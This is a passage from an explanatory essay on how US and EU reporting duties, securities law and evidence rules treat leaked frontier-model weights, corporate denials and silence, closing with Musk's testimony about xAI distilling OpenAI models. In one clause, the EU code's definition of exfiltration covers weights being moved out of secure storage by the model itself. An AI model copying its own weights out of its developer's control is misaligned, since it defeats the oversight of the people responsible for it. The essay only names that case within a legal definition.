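California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and they apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, which must describe how it protects unreleased weights. If a company has promised in its framework to report any theft, staying silent about one could break the law even if nobody is hurt.

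Both laws could also affect anonymous previews, because they require a frontier developer to publish a report on its own website, including the release date, no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer previewing such a model anonymously on OpenRouter would have to rely on that exception, and it is unclear whether a free public trial would qualify.

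### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A code of practice sets out the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

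Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "exfiltration of model weights", within five days of becoming aware of it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The duty applies even if nobody is injured, and the five days begin once the developer has a reasonable suspicion. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

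A company whose model weights were stolen could argue that it had nothing to report under the code until the stolen model did some damage. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, a definition the European Commission (2025) repeats in draft guidance. The list doesn't include the theft of weights, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. The AI Office could reply that the theft itself seriously harmed the company's property, and that the company had agreed to the five-day deadline.

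Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers for breaking the Act's reporting duty or for giving incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The one report that everybody can read

A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies with publicly traded shares to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would think it important. The company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, and must file a public notice on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is. The US Attorney General can postpone the notice if publishing it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The SEC has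 said that accidents can count as incidents, so the rule could cover a packaging mistake.

The notice must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. It does not have to confirm that a particular file on Hugging Face is the company's model, although readers could often work that out.

Private companies have no such duty. Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public when the numbat files appeared, so readers could infer nothing from the absence of a notice. A company that is about to list must still be careful, because investors can sue it over a materially false statement in its prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them.

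### A leak on a Monday

Suppose that the weights of an unreleased frontier model appear online on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer has publicly traded shares, earns more than $500 million a year, operates in New York and has signed the European code. By that evening, its staff have found that the file's hash matches that of one of their checkpoints. Nobody has suffered injury.

| Rule | Has the clock started? | Deadline | Who can read the report |
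|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | None yet. With an injury on Monday, 16 March | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | None yet. With an injury on Monday, Thursday evening | State officials |
| EU code of practice | Yes, on Monday | Saturday 6 March | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| SEC rule | Only when the company decides that the loss is material | 9 March, if it decides on Wednesday 3 March | Everybody |

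A truthful firm would report to the AI Office by Saturday and decide quickly whether the loss was material. The loss very probably would be material for a company whose main asset is its next model. The firm might also warn California and New York voluntarily. If it learned on 22 March that somebody had used the model to injure a person, it would have until 25 March to tell New York and until 6 April to tell California.

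Suppose that the uploader had quantized the weights, so that the hashes did not match and the firm was unsure. It would still have to report to the AI Office if it reasonably suspected a theft, and the code allows it to say which details it does not yet know. The SEC's four-day deadline would not have started to run, but the firm could not spend weeks on a comparison that its engineers could do in an afternoon. It could truthfully tell reporters that it was investigating.

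A firm that wanted to hide the loss would tell its staff not to write down their conclusions. It would also either delay deciding whether the loss was material or decide that an unfinished model was worth little. It would break its promise under the European code on Saturday, but it would not have broken any duty in California or New York to report the incident.

If all three firms declined to comment that week, outsiders could not tell them apart. Even the truthful firm might publish nothing until 9 March.

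### What the regulator knows and the public does not

Journalists cannot use public-records laws to get the incident reports in California or New York, because both states exempt them. The AI Act makes what developers tell the AI Office confidential. California will publish only anonymised totals, and the first set is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due a year later. If a famous leak led to the only theft reported that year, readers could easily guess which company was involved, but officials may leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security or trade secrets.

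A developer can therefore confirm a leak to a regulator while refusing to comment to the press, so the law makes its public silence only slightly more informative. A public denial becomes riskier, though, because officials would have a document from the company that contradicts it, and both states allow them to share reports with other parts of government.

A missing SEC notice is better evidence against a leak than a missing press statement. Suppose a listed company whose weights had leaked would file a notice within two weeks 70% of the time, and one whose weights had not leaked would never file. An observer who had thought the leak 50% likely to be real should lower that to 23% after two weeks without a notice. If companies with real leaks filed only 20% of the time, because most judged the loss immaterial, the observer should lower it only to 44%.

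### What a lie costs

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead people about whether it follows its safety framework. New York's amended law has the same rules. A denial such as "That file is not ours" does not clearly fall under any of these rules, but "Our weights are secure" probably does, because the framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights. A company with something to hide may prefer statements that the rules don't clearly cover, so the statement about security is somewhat better evidence.

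The fines may be smaller than the gain from a lie. A firm that expected to gain $10 million from a false denial would still profit after paying California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum is much higher, at $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, so the same lie would be profitable on average only if the chance of that fine were below 1 in 30. But the European fine is for failing to report or misleading the Commission, and does not cover what a spokesperson tells a newspaper.

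Securities law covers statements to newspapers if investors may rely on them. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 bans false statements of material fact and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling shares. It also applies to private companies that sell shares to investors. Shareholders can sue companies that break the rule, and an executive who does so deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years.

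In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court explained how this rule treats denials and silence. Basic, a maker of industrial materials, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold in the meantime sued. The Court noted that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. Basic could therefore have avoided the lawsuit by refusing to comment.

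Companies can also be fined for telling half-truths about stolen files. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies for playing down intrusions linked to a hack of the software company SolarWinds. Mimecast, an email security company, paid $990,000 after the SEC found that it had not disclosed what kind of source code the hackers took. Unisys paid $4 million for describing the risk of intrusions as hypothetical when it knew two had occurred. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

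These rules penalize false denials much more than silence, so they should lead some companies to stay silent instead of lying. The closed firm in the first invented example denied its own model with probability 0.2 and stayed silent with probability 0.5. If the threat of penalties changed those figures to 0.05 and 0.65, a denial would be much more believable, lowering the observer's estimate from 60% to 16% instead of to 43%. Silence would be a little more suspicious, raising the estimate from 60% to 62%.

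All this depends on somebody exposing the lie, most likely one of the company's own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public. It does not protect them for talking to journalists, and it might not protect an employee who reported a theft that the company had no duty to disclose. Other whistleblower laws could still protect employees in these cases.

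### The incentive not to investigate

In California, the 15 days to report an incident start when the developer discovers it, which gives a company a reason not to investigate. If a manager never orders a comparison of the files, the 15 days might never start. New York's wording partly closes this gap, because a developer that knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred cannot wait for a formal conclusion. But a company can still avoid learning the facts that would create that belief.

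The European code deals with the problem more directly, because its signatories agree to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and other outside sources. Ignoring a widely discussed file would therefore break the code. Signatories must also keep incident records for at least five years. The Commission adds that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to make companies less afraid of what they might find. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this principle will hold in practice.

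Denying a leak without checking is also risky under SB 53, which excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest belief is enough to protect the sender of a mistaken copyright notice, but a developer that never opened the file might struggle to show that its denial was reasonable.

Companies also have good reasons to investigate, since they need to know how the thief got in and whether other files are missing. A common compromise is to have outside lawyers run the investigation, so that attorney-client privilege may keep some of the findings out of court. The company then knows the truth, but its press office may not, so the person who writes "We have seen no evidence that this is our model" could indeed have seen none.

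### Admissions and silence in court

American courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for an opponent's own words, so if Meta sued Mistral over miqu, Meta could use Arthur Mensch's post about Llama 2 as evidence. Mistral could not normally use the same post to prove that the model was old, and Huawei could not use its own denial to prove its case.

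The rule also covers people a company authorised to speak, and employees talking about their own work while still employed. OpSec's notice could therefore be used against Meta. The anonymous account of Huawei's Pangu teams would be much harder to use, because the court would first need evidence that the writer worked at Huawei and that the subject was part of the writer's job.

An opponent's statement can be admissible even if it did not harm the speaker's interests and the speaker had no first-hand knowledge. The rule governs only what the jury may hear, so a chief executive's guess could be admissible and still deserve little weight.

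The exception for statements against interest, Rule 804(b)(3), is for speakers who cannot testify, such as an employee who admitted copying the weights and then fled abroad. The statement must have been so damaging that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, a confession to a crime also needs support from other circumstances.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must separate the parts of such a statement and admit only those that damage the speaker. Harris, a driver caught with cocaine, had confessed but also said that the drugs belonged to Williamson. The confession hurt Harris, but blaming Williamson might have earned him a lighter sentence. Readers can likewise give the unwelcome detail about Llama 2 more weight than the rest of Mensch's post.

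Courts sometimes treat silence as agreement. Under Rule 801(d)(2)(B), a person can adopt an accusation by failing to deny it, if they heard and understood it, were free to answer, and would naturally have answered had it been false. An unanswered letter counts only if the sender could reasonably have expected a correction. In *United States v. Hale* (1975), a case about a suspect's silence during police questioning, the Supreme Court remarked that silence is usually too ambiguous to prove much. No company would naturally answer every anonymous upload on Hugging Face, so Anthropic's silence about numbat would almost certainly not count as agreement. A court would be more likely to count a cloud provider's silence as agreement if a developer had written to accuse it of losing the developer's weights.

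### Elon Musk's testimony about xAI

On 30 April 2026 Elon Musk testified in a federal court in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI, Musk's competing company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, had distilled OpenAI's models. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*, Musk first replied that AI companies generally did this. When Savitt took that as a yes, Musk answered, "Partly."

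Reuters' *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot* (2026) reported that Musk said xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models, and Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also treated the answer as an admission. Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way, and Musk replied that it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". Validating a model can mean just checking its answers, so Musk may have been trying to narrow the admission.

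xAI had given a different account in December 2023. A user had posted a screenshot in which Grok refused a request because of "OpenAI's use case policy", The Hindu reported. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained on X that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had "accidentally picked up some of them" in its training data. Babuschkin called the problem very rare and added that xAI had used no OpenAI code, according to the Daily Dot.

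The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. Babuschkin was discussing the first version of Grok, and xAI could have started distilling OpenAI's models later. Code is also different from outputs. But anyone who took the 2023 post to mean that xAI would use ChatGPT's answers only by accident should have changed their mind in 2026.

Musk's answer is better evidence. Babuschkin conceded only what the screenshot had already shown and chose which questions to answer, whereas Musk had to answer Savitt's questions. A false answer could have been perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. A witness swears to all of their testimony, while OpSec had sworn only that it could act for Meta. Musk also could not be sure what Savitt already knew, since OpenAI could have searched its own records for xAI's accounts.

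A witness under oath can still be evasive. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, which was true but hid that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true, and left it to lawyers to follow up on evasive answers. Musk's remark about AI companies in general was the same kind of answer, and people learned more only because Savitt pressed the point. Reporters at a press conference seldom get to follow up this way, and a company can ignore their emails.

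Securities law had also given Musk a reason not to answer, and silence for that reason shows nothing about the facts. *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) reported that earlier in the week he avoided elaborating on xAI's status as a for-profit company because SpaceX, its new owner, was in the "quiet period" before a planned share offering.

Under the standard in *Williamson*, Musk's answer "Partly" is the valuable part of his testimony because it hurt xAI. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models. Musk's claim that other AI companies do the same is poor evidence against them because it made xAI look better. He did not say which versions of Grok were involved or how much of their training used OpenAI's models.
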